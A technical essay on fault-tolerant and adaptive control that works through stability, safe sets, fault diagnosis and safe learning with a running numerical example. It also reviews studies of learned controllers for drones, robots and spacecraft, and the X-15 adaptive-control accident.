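Verhaegen and colleagues give an example with the plant 1/(s − 1), which is engineers' notation for ẏ = y + u. Without control, its output y grows exponentially. The controller, 1.5 + 5/s, sets the input u to 1.5 times the tracking error plus 5 times the error's integral over time. In the simulation, the output follows a sine wave for 20 seconds. The actuator then loses half its effectiveness, and the loop becomes unstable.

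A short derivation gives the largest loss that this loop can tolerate. With the reference at zero and an actuator that delivers σu, the loop is

ẏ = y − σ(1.5y + 5∫y dt)

Differentiating once removes the integral:

ÿ + (1.5σ − 1)ẏ + 5σy = 0

This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with 1.5σ − 1 as the friction. The oscillation dies out only if the friction is positive, so σ must exceed 2/3. The healthy loop has a friction of 0.5. At σ = 0.5 the friction is −0.25, and the oscillation doubles in size about every 5.5 seconds.

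The threshold depends on the controller. If the factor of 1.5 were 3, the loop would stay stable down to σ = 1/3. A stuck offset ū would not change either threshold, because it is constant and disappears when we differentiate.

### The running example with a faulty actuator

In the running example, suppose the actuator delivers σ times the clipped command. Near zero, the undisturbed loop multiplies the state by 1.2 − 0.7σ at each step. Far from zero, the strongest correction is σ instead of 1, so the state recovers from the worst disturbance only if |x| is below 5σ − 0.5.

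| Effectiveness σ | Undisturbed factor near zero | Ultimate bound | Largest safe set with the trained controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.31 | 3.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 0.39 | 0.93 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | None | None |
| 0 | 1.2 | None | None |

At σ = 0.5 the loop is still stable, and an operator watching it near zero might notice only that it settles more slowly. But the safe set has shrunk from 4.5 to 2.0. If the fault occurs when the state is 3, which was safe before the fault, the state rises to 3.1, 3.22 and 3.36 even with the controller's full command and no disturbance. It violates the constraint of 6 at step 11, or at step 8 with the worst disturbance.

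Doubling every command fully compensates for the fault near zero, since 1.2 − 0.5 × 1.4 is again 0.5. It doesn't help at a state of 3, because the actuator was already at its limit. Verhaegen and colleagues warn about this repair for the same reason, and recommend accepting some loss of performance after a fault instead of trying to compensate for it completely.

If the system must tolerate the fault σ = 0.5, it has to stay within |x| ≤ 2 at all times while healthy. The trained controller keeps that set invariant, so the requirement is achievable, but the restriction excludes more than half of the healthy safe set.

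At σ = 0.3 the trained controller fails, but a stronger controller, u = −4x clipped at 1, would keep the system safe, with |x| ≤ 1. Below σ = 0.12 no controller can keep the state bounded against the worst disturbance, so recovery requires more equipment.

### The running example with a faulty sensor

Now let the actuator be healthy and the sensor read 1 too high. The controller computes −0.7(x + 1), and near zero the loop becomes

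x[k+1] = 0.5x[k] − 0.7 + w[k]

Without disturbances, the state settles where x = 0.5x − 0.7, which is −1.4. The motion remains bounded, and the disturbance moves the state at most 0.2 from this resting point. The set |x| ≤ 4.5 also remains safe, because the bias is below the limit of 3.07 found earlier for sensor errors. The fault therefore reduces accuracy but preserves stability and safety. A bias of 3.5 would be dangerous because it would move the resting point to −4.9, and a steady disturbance of −0.1 would then push the state past the safety limit.

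Near zero, a sensor that reads half the true value has the same effect as an actuator at half strength, because both halve the correction. Farther from zero, the faults differ because the faulty sensor leaves the actuator's full strength available. At x = 4.5, the reading of 2.25 is still enough to trigger the full command, so the safe set stays at 4.5 instead of shrinking to 2.0.

### How much delay the plant allows

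Suppose the actuator fails completely when the state is 2, and an identical spare is available. Until the spare takes over, the worst disturbance drives the state to 2.5, 3.1, 3.82 and 4.68 over four steps. The spare can bring the state back from 3.82, which is within the safe set's limit of 4.5, but not from 4.68 if the disturbance persists. The system can therefore survive three steps of delay but not four.

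Without control, a state x > 0 can grow to 1.2ⁿ(x + 0.5) − 0.5 after n steps. The system can tolerate ten steps of delay from 0.2, the edge of the normal operating range, but not even one from 4. If diagnosis and switching take four steps, the healthy system must stay within |x| ≤ 1.91 to be sure of recovery. Slower diagnosis therefore shrinks the usable range, as a weaker actuator does.

Part of the delay is unavoidable. At each step the monitor can compute the residual

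r[k+1] = y[k+1] − 1.2y[k] − u[k]

In a healthy system the residual equals the disturbance, so its magnitude never exceeds 0.1. When the actuator fails at x = 2, the missing command of −1 makes the residual about 1, and the monitor detects a fault after one step. It cannot yet isolate the fault, because a sensor that suddenly reads 1 too high would produce the same residual. At the next step the failed actuator again gives a residual of about 1, whereas the biased sensor would give about −0.2. Isolating the fault therefore takes two steps, which leaves one step to start the spare.

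Diagnosis can take much longer when the state stays near zero. At σ = 0.5, the residual is certain to exceed 0.1 only when the command is larger than 0.4, which means |x| is above 0.57. An actuator that has lost half its strength can therefore go unnoticed until a large disturbance arrives and the controller needs full strength.

Verhaegen and colleagues describe the same pattern in real systems. Just after a fault, there are too few measurements to diagnose it, and the first estimates are imprecise. They conclude that the controller must cope with uncertain estimates and at least keep the system stable until better ones arrive.

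### One controller for every fault, or a diagnosis first

A passive design uses one fixed controller for all faults on the list. Verhaegen and colleagues write the design problem as

minimise over controllers K the largest value of J(δ, f, K) over all uncertainties δ and faults f

where J measures how badly the closed loop performs, and is infinite if the loop is unstable. The controller needs no diagnosis, so there is no delay and there are no false alarms. An active design diagnoses the fault and then changes the controller. It solves a similar problem, but K may depend on the estimated fault, and the worst case covers only the errors in that estimate.

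To compare what each design gains in the running example, suppose σ can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1 and the controllers have the form u = −θx.

| Design | Ultimate bound, healthy | Ultimate bound, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the healthy plant, θ = 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Passive, θ = 1.6 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Active, θ = 1.2, then 2.4 after diagnosis | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The passive design performs worse than necessary whenever the actuator is healthy, which is nearly always. Verhaegen and colleagues therefore consider passive designs suitable mainly for faults with small effects, but they note that a fixed controller has the advantage of less hardware and software that can fail. At σ = 0.5, the safe set stays at 2.0 for every choice of θ.

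The active design depends on a correct diagnosis. After a false alarm, the controller would apply u = −2.4x to a healthy actuator. Each step would then multiply a small state by −1.2, so the state would alternate in sign and grow until the actuator's limit stopped the growth. It would then keep oscillating with an amplitude of about 0.5.

If the fault is missed, the active design stays at θ = 1.2, which is stable at σ = 0.5. The missed fault is still dangerous because other parts of the system keep relying on the safe set for the healthy actuator. A safety filter that uses |x| ≤ 4.5 as the safe set would allow the state to reach 3, from which the weakened actuator cannot recover.

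Designers trade these errors against each other by adjusting the residual threshold. At 0.1, the running example has no false alarms while the disturbance stays within its bound, but an unexpected gust of 0.15 would trigger one. Raising the threshold to 0.2 prevents this, but the monitor is then guaranteed to detect the half-strength actuator only when |x| is above 0.86, instead of 0.57.

Many active designs prepare a controller for each listed fault and either switch between these controllers or blend their commands according to how probable each fault appears. These designs can fail when the actual fault lies between the listed ones, and Verhaegen and colleagues note that blending can destabilise the loop. Other designs recompute the controller after the diagnosis, which covers more faults but requires much more computation during operation.

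The theory is weak where diagnosis connects to control. According to Verhaegen and colleagues, most research studies one of the two and either ignores the other or assumes that it is perfect. As a result, even when a diagnosis method and a control method have each been proven to work separately, there may be no proof that they work together.

### Redundancy

Neither design can recover from a fault unless the remaining equipment can do the job. The simplest form of redundancy is duplication. With three sensors for the same quantity, majority voting identifies a single faulty one, but it can fail when two are faulty at once. Sensors are usually small enough to duplicate, but duplicate actuators are often too large, heavy or expensive.

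Different equipment can sometimes do the job of a failed component. Verhaegen and colleagues give the example of United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10 that lost its hydraulics and could no longer move any of its control surfaces. The crew steered with the throttles of the two wing engines and crash-landed in Sioux City, where 184 of the 296 people on board survived. Engineers later automated this technique in the propulsion-controlled aircraft, which is designed to steer with its engines alone after a total hydraulic failure.

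Analytic redundancy replaces some extra hardware with a model. In the running example, the model predicts what the sensor should read, and the residual shows when the actual reading differs. But one sensor and one model cannot distinguish every pair of faults. Suppose the sensor has developed a bias of 1 so slowly that there was no initial jump. The bias then adds −0.2 to every residual. An actuator that always pushes 0.2 too far in the negative direction has the same effect when the sensor is healthy. The two faults produce identical measurements forever, even though the reading is 1 too high with the sensor fault and correct with the actuator fault. A second, healthy sensor would show which fault had occurred.

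*Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (Wafi, 2026) gives the general condition for separating such faults. For a linear system with n states, r constant fault signals and p sensors, a certain matrix with n + p rows must have rank n + r, so there can be no more unknown fault signals than sensors. The running example has two unknown faults and one sensor, so it does not meet this condition.

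### Learned controllers for drones

From the late 1990s into the 2000s, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project flew neural networks designed to control damaged aircraft. It tested them on a modified F-15, using software to imitate damage such as a jammed tail surface. The later networks kept learning in flight. As late as 2010, Verhaegen and colleagues wrote that few reconfigurable flight controllers had run on physical systems and none on commercial aircraft.

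Much of the recent work uses small drones. *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) keeps a conventional controller and adds a learned correction of at most 20% of its command. Another network infers a compact description of the drone's current dynamics from the last second of motion and commands. The learned policy uses this description to choose its correction, so the design is active even though it doesn't identify the specific fault.

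In simulation, one motor lost up to 36% of its thrust. With the new learned method, the drone succeeded in 95% of 100 trials, compared with 86% for an earlier learned adaptation method and 53% for the conventional controller alone. The new method beat the earlier one by only nine trials, but it also did better on two drones not used in training, with success rates of 91% and 96%. The average position error was still about twice that of a healthy drone. A trial counted as a success if the drone stayed within 17 cm of its target for just one second, and Kim and colleagues excluded complete motor failure.

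*Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) tested a learned controller in simulation on faults absent from its training, with the four thrusters set to 0.8, 0.9, 0.85 and 1.1 times their normal strength. The controller still recovered from strong pushes, but only from a much smaller range of them than with healthy thrusters. This is the same effect as the shrinking safe set in the running example. A predictive controller failed in almost every push test, but the comparison is uneven because a version that estimated the fault would probably do much better.

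### Thruster failures without fault sensors

Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026), in *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, study a robot that floats on a flat surface and moves with eight thrusters and a reaction wheel. They consider it representative of small robots for microgravity laboratories and shallow-water inspection. Its thrusters can weaken, stop working or jam open. To succeed, the robot must reach a target and stay within 5 cm of it for 50 consecutive steps.

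Castan and Olivarez-Mendez train two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the controller. The critic predicts future reward to help train the actor and is not used afterwards. They give the true condition of every thruster to the critic but not to the actor. The critic can then evaluate a command given the fault, without attributing the fault's effects to the command.

| Controller | Success with four faulty thrusters |
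|---|---|
| Baseline without this training | 4.8% |
| Controllers with memory, trained on faults with an ordinary critic | 4.0% at best |
| Controller without memory, informed critic | 66.4% |
| Controller with memory, informed critic | 70.2% |
| Controller that receives the true faults during operation | 82.4% |

The most surprising result is the 66.4% for the controller without memory. This controller is purely passive: it cannot compare its past commands with the resulting motion, so it cannot diagnose faults. Adding memory improves the result by less than four percentage points. The first row is harder to interpret because the paper describes its baseline as trained without faults in one place and with faults in another, so the second row is a fairer comparison.

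Success depended heavily on the kind of fault. The best controller succeeded in 96.2% of runs with four weakened thrusters, 72.7% with four jammed open, and 52.2% with four dead. Knowing the faults would have raised the last figure to 80.1%, so the lack of diagnosis reduces success most when the damage is worst. When the four faults occurred mid-run, success fell from 70.2% to 64.7%.

All these results come from simulations in which the robot moves in only two dimensions. There is less evidence from real water, but Castan and Olivarez-Mendez cite a controller by Hamamatsu and colleagues that brought damaged underwater robots to the surface in 85.7% of real-world trials without identifying the fault.

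### Walking robots and robot arms

*Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) takes the active approach. A network called HealthNet estimates the effectiveness of each joint from the last ten observations and commands, and the controller receives these estimates as extra inputs. During training, a simulator weakens joints at random and supplies the true effectiveness values. The table compares this controller with one trained without faults and one trained on the same faults but without health estimates.

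| Simulated task with weakened joints | No training on faults | Trained on faults, no estimates | With health estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, flat ground (average return) | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Two-legged robot, flat ground (average return) | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Robot arm stacking cubes (success rate) | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

Training on faults helped the walking robots only a little without estimates of the damage to each joint. Knowing the location of the damage also mattered, since performance fell to 82% of the full system's when a single score for overall damage replaced these estimates. The paper reports a gain of 928% for the two-legged robot with six to eight weakened joints, but this is mostly because the baseline's return had fallen to 3.94. The new controller beat the baseline in only 84% of the two-legged robot's fault conditions.

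These results seem to conflict with those of Castan and Olivarez-Mendez, who found that training their controller's internal estimate to match the true faults lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points compared with their best controller. The two studies used different robots and tasks, and Zhang and colleagues did not test a critic that knows the true faults. So it is still unclear whether explicit diagnosis helps a learned controller or whether better training can replace it.

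Two papers have tested fault-tolerant controllers on a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. *Beyond Topology* (2025) first disabled each of the 12 joints of a simulated Go2, one at a time, while it walked at 1 m/s. Its controller, which uses the robot's symmetry and receives no information about the fault, had the highest average return of seven methods for every type of joint. When a rear calf joint was disabled on the real Go2, the robot followed commands more accurately and walked more steadily with this controller. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) trains expert controllers for particular failures, including the loss of both hind legs, and compares them with a single controller for all cases. For the loss of one leg, the training rewards the robot for shifting its weight over the healthy legs.

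Such work covers only the faults its designers chose. *FT-WBC* (2026) notes that even the broader studies use predefined fault settings and consider only walking. If the robot also carries an arm, a weak leg affects the arm's reach and steadiness, which a controller that only keeps the robot upright may not preserve.

### Spacecraft

Fault tolerance is especially valuable in space, where repair is rarely possible. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 203 papers, including a group on attitude control, which keeps a spacecraft pointing in the right direction. Some learned controllers receive no fault information and rely on training that included similar faults. Others receive estimates from a separate diagnostic system such as FaultNet, a network that uses recent data to estimate each actuator's offset and loss of effectiveness.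 One design, StAR-RL, returns control to a conventional controller when its stability criteria are not met, much like a Simplex architecture.

Lu and colleagues find that the evidence comes mainly from simulation. They caution that performance should be attributed to the whole system, since conventional estimators and controllers often handle part of the task. The strongest flight result in the review comes from the small satellite InnoCube, in trials that did not test faults. A learned attitude controller met its accuracy target in all seven trials in orbit, while the satellite's standard controller met it in three of seven.

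### Where there are proofs

The success rates and returns above are averages over simulated faults, with a few hardware tests, and none comes with a proof that the damaged system stays stable or safe.

Wafi proves part of a complete system. An estimator for a quadcopter computes the faults from the measurements, and the software subtracts them from the commands and readings. If the fault signal changes by at most δ per step and there are no disturbances, the estimation error e satisfies

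‖e[k]‖ ≤ Mρᵏ‖e[0]‖ + Mδ/(1 − ρ), up to a constant factor in the last term

where M is at least 1 and ρ is between 0 and 1. This is input-to-state stability with the change in the fault as the disturbance. The error vanishes if the fault is constant, and a further theorem adds a term for bounded disturbances. The proof applies to a linear model near hover. It is also weak for a sudden loss of effectiveness, because the additive fault −(1 − σ)u then changes as fast as the command. The learned controller has no such guarantee. It trained without faults, and Wafi tested how well it tracks its target only in simulation.

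Existing verifiers could in principle provide the missing proof for a passive design. An engineer can add σ to the box as another dimension, as with the uncertain growth factor, and let it range from 0.5 to 1. In the running example, V(x) = |x| passes this check for levels just below 2.0, outside a neighbourhood of zero. Since the same V falls for every permitted σ, the proof also covers an actuator that weakens suddenly or recovers at any step.

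An active design is harder to verify because the model must include the diagnosis software, its mistakes and its delay. A certificate for the healthy plant may also no longer hold after a fault. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) addresses a related problem by repairing a neural barrier certificate when conditions change after deployment. To use such a method after a fault, the system would need a correct model of the damage and enough time to repair the certificate before the state left the new safe set.

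## Controllers that keep learning while they operate

A proof about a fixed controller no longer applies once learning changes the controller's parameters, unless the proof also covers the new values. Suppose learning changes the gain in the running example's controller, u = −0.7x. At a gain of 0.21, a steady disturbance eventually causes the system to violate the constraint. At a gain of 2.3, each correction overshoots so much that the state changes sign and grows in magnitude by 10% per step.

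Proving each new controller stable on its own is not enough either. Two loops can both be stable and still diverge when the system alternates between them, as the earlier two-variable example did. The engineer therefore has to treat the parameters θ as part of the state:

x[k+1] = f(x[k], π(x[k], θ[k]), w[k])

θ[k+1] = h(θ[k], x[k], x[k+1])

Here h is the learning rule. The proof must show that x and θ both stay bounded and that g(x[k], u[k]) ≤ 0 at every step, including the early steps when the controller is still poor. Most reinforcement learning methods do not guarantee this. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) point out in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* that such methods find good policies only in the long term, and that the policies they try along the way may break the system.

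### Adaptive flight control and the X-15

Adaptive control, the oldest theory of learning controllers, began with autopilots in the 1950s. Fast aircraft flew at such a wide range of speeds and altitudes that no single set of controller gains worked for all of them. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the basic idea to the "MIT rule" of 1958, which adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the squared tracking error, much as gradient descent trains a neural network today. The rule had no stability proof, and engineers soon found that it could destabilise the control loop, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the error.

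One of the three X-15 rocket planes flew with another unproven rule. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) describes the plane's MH-96 controller, which kept its gains as high as it could. The controller monitored its own output near 0.5 cycles per second, where instability was likely to appear. It lowered the gains when the oscillation there passed a threshold and raised them otherwise. Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the two with fixed gains.

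On 15 November 1967 an electrical disturbance degraded the controls at 85,000 feet. The aircraft's heading drifted during the climb, and at its peak altitude of 266,000 feet the nose pointed 15 degrees to the right. It then entered a spin at Mach 5. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet into an inverted dive, but the MH-96 began to oscillate and prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke apart under loads of 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways, and Adams died.

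Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight, representing the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulation reproduced the drift, the spin and the oscillation, but not the recovery from the spin or an excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre earlier in the flight. A modern adaptive controller with a stability proof completed the mission in the same simulation. Dydek and colleagues conclude that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller. The evidence does not support so broad a conclusion, because the 80% loss is their assumption about what the disturbance did.

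The controller was only part of the cause. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) attribute the accident to the controller's behaviour, interactions between the aircraft's systems, and oversights in the design of the pilot's interface. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, Adams may have suffered from vertigo, and the accident board recommended a heading indicator in the control room and medical screening of pilots. The accident shows that an adaptive controller with a long record of successful flights can still fail in conditions its rule did not allow for.

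### One Lyapunov function for two errors

From the 1960s, researchers stopped choosing the learning rule first and checking stability afterwards. They wrote down a Lyapunov function and chose the rule that made it decrease. The simplest case is a continuous-time plant ẋ = ax + u with an unknown growth rate a. The controller is u = −θx, and the learning rule is

θ̇ = cx², with c > 0

Let θ* be a gain that would stabilise the plant comfortably, say a + 1. Nobody needs to know its value. The Lyapunov function adds the squared state to the squared error in the parameter:

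V = x² + (θ − θ*)²/c

Its rate of change is

V̇ = 2(a − θ)x² + 2(θ − θ*)x² = 2(a − θ*)x² = −2x²

The unknown gain error enters the first term through the plant and the second through the learning rule, and the two contributions cancel. V never rises, so x and θ both stay bounded, and x converges to zero. In the general method, x becomes the tracking error, the difference between the plant's state and the state of a reference model with the desired behaviour.

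The cancellation requires the engineer to know the sign of the actuator's effect, because with reversed wiring a higher gain would push the state further from its target. When the controller measures only part of the state, the standard proofs also require knowledge of the plant's order or relative degree, and they exclude plants with certain unstable internal dynamics. In discrete time, a large state can change the gain too much in one step, so designers divide the update by a term such as 1 + x².

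The parameters must also enter linearly. A neural network meets this condition if only the weights of its last layer change, because its output is then a weighted sum of fixed signals, and a quadratic V still works. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that very few proofs cover networks whose hidden layers also adapt.

### What the data must contain

The proof shows that the state converges to zero, but not that the gain θ converges to any particular value. Learning stops as the error vanishes, so the final gain depends on the starting state. In the running example without clipping or disturbance, suppose θ starts at 0.7 and grows by 0.1x² at each step. Then θ settles at 0.83 if x starts at 1 and at 1.2 if x starts at 2.

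To identify the true parameters, the data must be varied enough, a condition called persistent excitation. Let φ[k] be the vector of signals that multiply the unknown parameters. The data are persistently exciting if there are a window length N and a number α > 0 such that, for every k,

φ[k]φ[k]ᵀ + φ[k+1]φ[k+1]ᵀ + … + φ[k+N]φ[k+N]ᵀ ≥ αI

In words, every window of data contains at least a fixed amount of information about every combination of parameters.

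Suppose an engineer knows only that the running example has the form x[k+1] = ax[k] + bu[k] + w[k]. While the controller applies u = −0.7x, the undisturbed plant follows x[k+1] = (a − 0.7b)x[k]. The true values a = 1.2 and b = 1 give a factor of 0.5, but so do a = 1.9 and b = 2. No amount of data from this loop can distinguish these two pairs of values, because u is always the same multiple of x. Adding a small, varying test signal to the command makes it possible to distinguish them, but it also disturbs the plant.

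Good control therefore tends to remove the information that learning needs. The theory addresses this by making control independent of learning. Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that tracking can succeed without persistent excitation. This holds for an ideal plant, but a lack of excitation becomes dangerous when there are disturbances.

### Parameter drift

Suppose the disturbance in the running example is now +0.1 or −0.1 at random at each step, still without clipping. The learning rule adds 0.1x² to θ, so θ never decreases. The average of x² is about 0.01/(1 − (1.2 − θ)²), so θ, starting from 0.7, grows by roughly 0.0013 per step at first. After roughly 1,100 steps it passes 2.2, above which the loop is unstable. The state then alternates in sign and grows, which raises θ even faster, and the loop never recovers.

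An operator would get little warning, because for about the first 900 steps the typical size of the state is no larger than at the start, and around θ = 1.2 it is slightly smaller. The problem develops in the last 200 steps.

The Lyapunov proof fails because the disturbance adds a term 2xw to V̇. When x is smaller than w and has the same sign, V rises. The state is then near zero and carries almost no information about the gain, but the rule still increases the gain in response to the small state that remains.

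The result is milder if the actuator's limit of 1 applies. The gain never falls below 0.7, so the controller still applies full force near the edge of the safe set, and |x| ≤ 4.5 remains invariant. The system therefore stays safe, but learning makes the equilibrium unstable, and the state ends up oscillating within about 1.1 of the equilibrium. The gain still grows without bound.

Adaptation rules that can move parameters in both directions may produce bursting. While the loop is quiet, the parameters drift until the loop becomes unstable and oscillates. The oscillation provides informative data that brings the parameters back to good values, the loop settles, and the cycle repeats. Annaswamy and Fradkov warn that a neural controller that keeps adapting is highly prone to the same behaviour if the plant changes after training, and they call the analysis of that case an open problem.

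### The counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues

The drift above needs a stability limit to run into. A first-order plant in continuous time has no upper limit on the gain, so early proofs could tolerate a rising θ. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed why this was no protection. Their best-known example has a slow part that the designer models and a fast part that the designer leaves out:

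y = [2/(s + 1)] × [229/(s² + 30s + 229)] u

The fast part dies out at a rate of 15 per second, so it seems negligible beside the slow part, whose rate is 1. With the slow part alone, u = −θy is stable for every positive θ. With both parts, the loop's characteristic equation is

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458θ = 0

and its solutions all die out only if 229 + 458θ is less than 31 × 259, which means θ must stay below about 17. At that limit the loop oscillates at 16.1 radians per second. A persistent disturbance, or a reference signal at an unlucky frequency, can make the adaptive gain drift past it.

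In the 1983 preprint, Rohrs and colleagues traced the problem to two operators with infinite gain inside the adaptive loop. The small-gain theorem therefore cannot guarantee that the loop tolerates even very small neglected dynamics.

Every physical plant has fast dynamics that its model omits, so the result applied to the assumptions behind all the existing proofs. However, it covered only the algorithms of the time and was not an impossibility theorem. The journal printed the paper with a commentary by Karl Åström and a note that it had "spurred much discussion" and further research. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, one later answer by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, establishes robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose states the controller can measure, without earlier restrictions on the plant's initial state.

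### Dead zones, leakage and projection

Three fixes for drift became standard. A dead zone stops learning when the error is so small that the disturbance alone could have caused it. Leakage steadily pulls the parameters towards a preferred value, as regularisation does in machine learning. Projection, which Matsutani and colleagues use, moves any parameter that leaves its allowed range back to the edge of that range.

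| Learning rule in the running example | Gain after a long run with random ±0.1 | When the protection ends |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1x² | Passes 2.2, then diverges | With any persistent disturbance |
| Dead zone: add 0.1x² only if \|x\| exceeds 0.2 | 0.7 | Disturbances keep exceeding 0.2 |
| Leakage: add 0.1x² − 0.01(θ − 0.7) | About 0.82 | Random disturbances exceed about 0.28 |
| Projection: add 0.1x², but keep θ between 0.7 and 1.7 | 1.7 | The plant's growth factor leaves the range 0.7 to 1.7 |

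None of these rules brings the gain to its best value, 1.2. The dead zone leaves a working controller unchanged even though a better one exists. Projection lets the gain drift to the edge of its range, but the earlier proof covers gains between 0.7 and 1.7, so the ultimate bound is still 0.2.

The effect of leakage depends on the value it pulls the gain towards. If that value were zero instead of 0.7, a calm spell of about 125 steps would bring the gain below 0.2, where the plant is unstable again.

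Persistent excitation is a fourth defence. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a theorem that all signals stay bounded if the excitation is large enough compared with the disturbance. Clipping needs separate treatment. While the actuator is at its limit, the error persists and the learning rule keeps raising a gain that has no further effect. The usual method computes how much of the error the clipping caused and excludes that part from learning. If the plant is unstable without control, the resulting guarantee holds only for starting states in a limited region.

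### Expanding a certified region

The guarantees in adaptive control are mostly that signals stay bounded. Safe learning, a more recent line of work, requires a region that the plant provably does not leave while the controller improves. The 2016 paper *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems with Gaussian Processes* estimated a plant's region of attraction through experiments that stayed inside that region with high probability. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the idea to a controller that changes.

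Their method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty, with less uncertainty near the data. It starts from a controller that already stabilises the plant in a small region, then repeats these steps:

1. Improve the controller on the current model.
2. Find the largest level set of the Lyapunov function V in which V provably falls.
3. Inside that set, choose the state and command with the most uncertain outcome, provided that the next state will also lie in the set.
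4. Take the measurement, with the current controller as a backup, and update the model.

The second step checks that, at each point x on a grid of states, the highest plausible value of V at the next state is below V(x) − Lτ. Here τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and L limits how fast the change in V can vary between points. If the region shrinks after an update, the program can return to the previous controller, whose proof still holds.

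With a chosen probability, an idealised version of the method stays inside the true region of attraction in every round. After a finite number of measurements, it also certifies at least as much as a comparison method that knows the outcomes inside the safe set to within a small error ε. The practical version has only the first guarantee.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested it on a simulated pendulum whose initial model had too little mass and no friction. A network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons learned to balance the pendulum without letting it fall, and after 50 measurements the certified region was much larger than the initial one. But the experiment used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires, so the stated probability applied to each state separately rather than to the whole region. The plant had only two state variables, and a grid is impractical for systems with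 many more. Safety here means only staying inside the region of attraction, so a constraint on position or speed would need its own check.

### When data contradict the model

The Gaussian process can also learn the disturbance bound. In the framework of Fisac and colleagues, the bound varies from state to state, and the software computes the safe set from it. New data can tighten the bound and so enlarge the safe set. If the data contradict the bound, the software becomes more conservative.

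In the running example, the residual used for fault diagnosis equals the disturbance when the system is healthy. If the residual of a healthy system is 0.13, the assumed disturbance bound of 0.1 is too low. Raising the bound to 0.15 reduces the limit of the safe set from 4.5 to 4.25. If the state is already at 4.4, it is outside the new safe set and the correction comes too late.

The software therefore has to react before the bound fails. Fisac and colleagues prove that if the present disturbance is inside its bound by a distance m, it will stay inside for at least

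Δt = m / ((L_d + L_D)C)

Here C is the greatest speed at which the state can move, and L_d and L_D limit how quickly the disturbance and its bound change with the state. When m becomes small, the software can retreat while the model is still valid. This works for disturbances that depend smoothly on the state, such as air flow near the ground, but it gives no warning of a sudden gust.

### Checking an update before using it

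A simpler approach keeps the controller fixed while it operates. A learning algorithm trains a new controller in the background, a verifier checks it, and the system adopts it only if the proof succeeds.

The system must switch to a new controller only when the state is inside that controller's safe set. If the safe set is |x| ≤ 3 and the state is 4, the old controller must first bring the state inside 3. If every accepted controller is also required to decrease the same Lyapunov function V, frequent switches cannot destabilise the loop, because V falls whatever the order of the updates.

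Verification is too slow to run between control steps. The quadrotor proofs described earlier took from 49 seconds to almost nine hours. But the old controller's proof remains valid during the check, so the check can take as long as necessary. The approach is better suited to gradual improvement than to recovery from a sudden fault, which may leave only a few steps to respond.

### What happens during training

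A controller's record after training is weak evidence of how many violations occurred during training. A method that allows an average of 0.01 violations per run allows 100 violations over 10,000 training runs, and a limit on the final controller does not cover the controllers tried before it.

Much current work avoids the question by training controllers before they operate. The 2026 tutorial by Schoellig and colleagues focuses on this offline learning. For reinforcement learning with a learned model, it lists Lyapunov functions, barrier functions, safety filters and soft constraints as methods for safety. Soft constraints limit violations only on average. The tutorial's examples of tuning directly on hardware adjust only a few parameters of a conventional controller, using a statistical model to select the next values to try.

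*L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes a flight test of Learn-to-Fly, a system that models an aircraft while flying it. Engineers used feedback to the flaps to remove the aircraft's natural roll stability, and added test inputs to excite its motion. The aircraft had large tracking errors and several roll oscillations at first, which subsided as the software updated its model. A human pilot flying the same aircraft by remote control also had large oscillations on the first attempt. Such a start is acceptable for a test aircraft with room to spare, but might not be near an obstacle.

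### Informative data and cautious sets

In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described this conflict as dual control. A command must probe the plant enough for the controller to learn about it, but it must also be cautious, because too much probing harms control.

The running example shows how far caution can limit learning. Suppose the growth factor a is 1.2, but the engineer can rule out only values above 1.5. The safe set is then |x| ≤ 1.8. As before, a measurement at state x determines a to within 0.1/|x|, so the best place to measure is the edge of the set. If the disturbance happens to be zero during each measurement, measuring at 1.8 extends the limit to 3.52, measuring there extends it to 3.94, and the next measurement extends it to 3.99. Further measurements like these would never extend it past 4.0, although the true limit is 4.5. Only a measurement with a disturbance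 close to −0.1 would narrow the range of a enough to reach the true limit.

Larger disturbances widen the gap. With a bound of 0.3, the same procedure stops at 2.0 when the true limit is 3.5. With a bound of 0.5, the set |x| ≤ 2.5 is safe, but a single measurement with no disturbance never enlarges the procedure's set. The engineer then needs either many measurements, so that some are taken when the disturbance is near its extremes, or knowledge from outside the safe set, such as a better physical model or tests on a rig where a violation does no harm.

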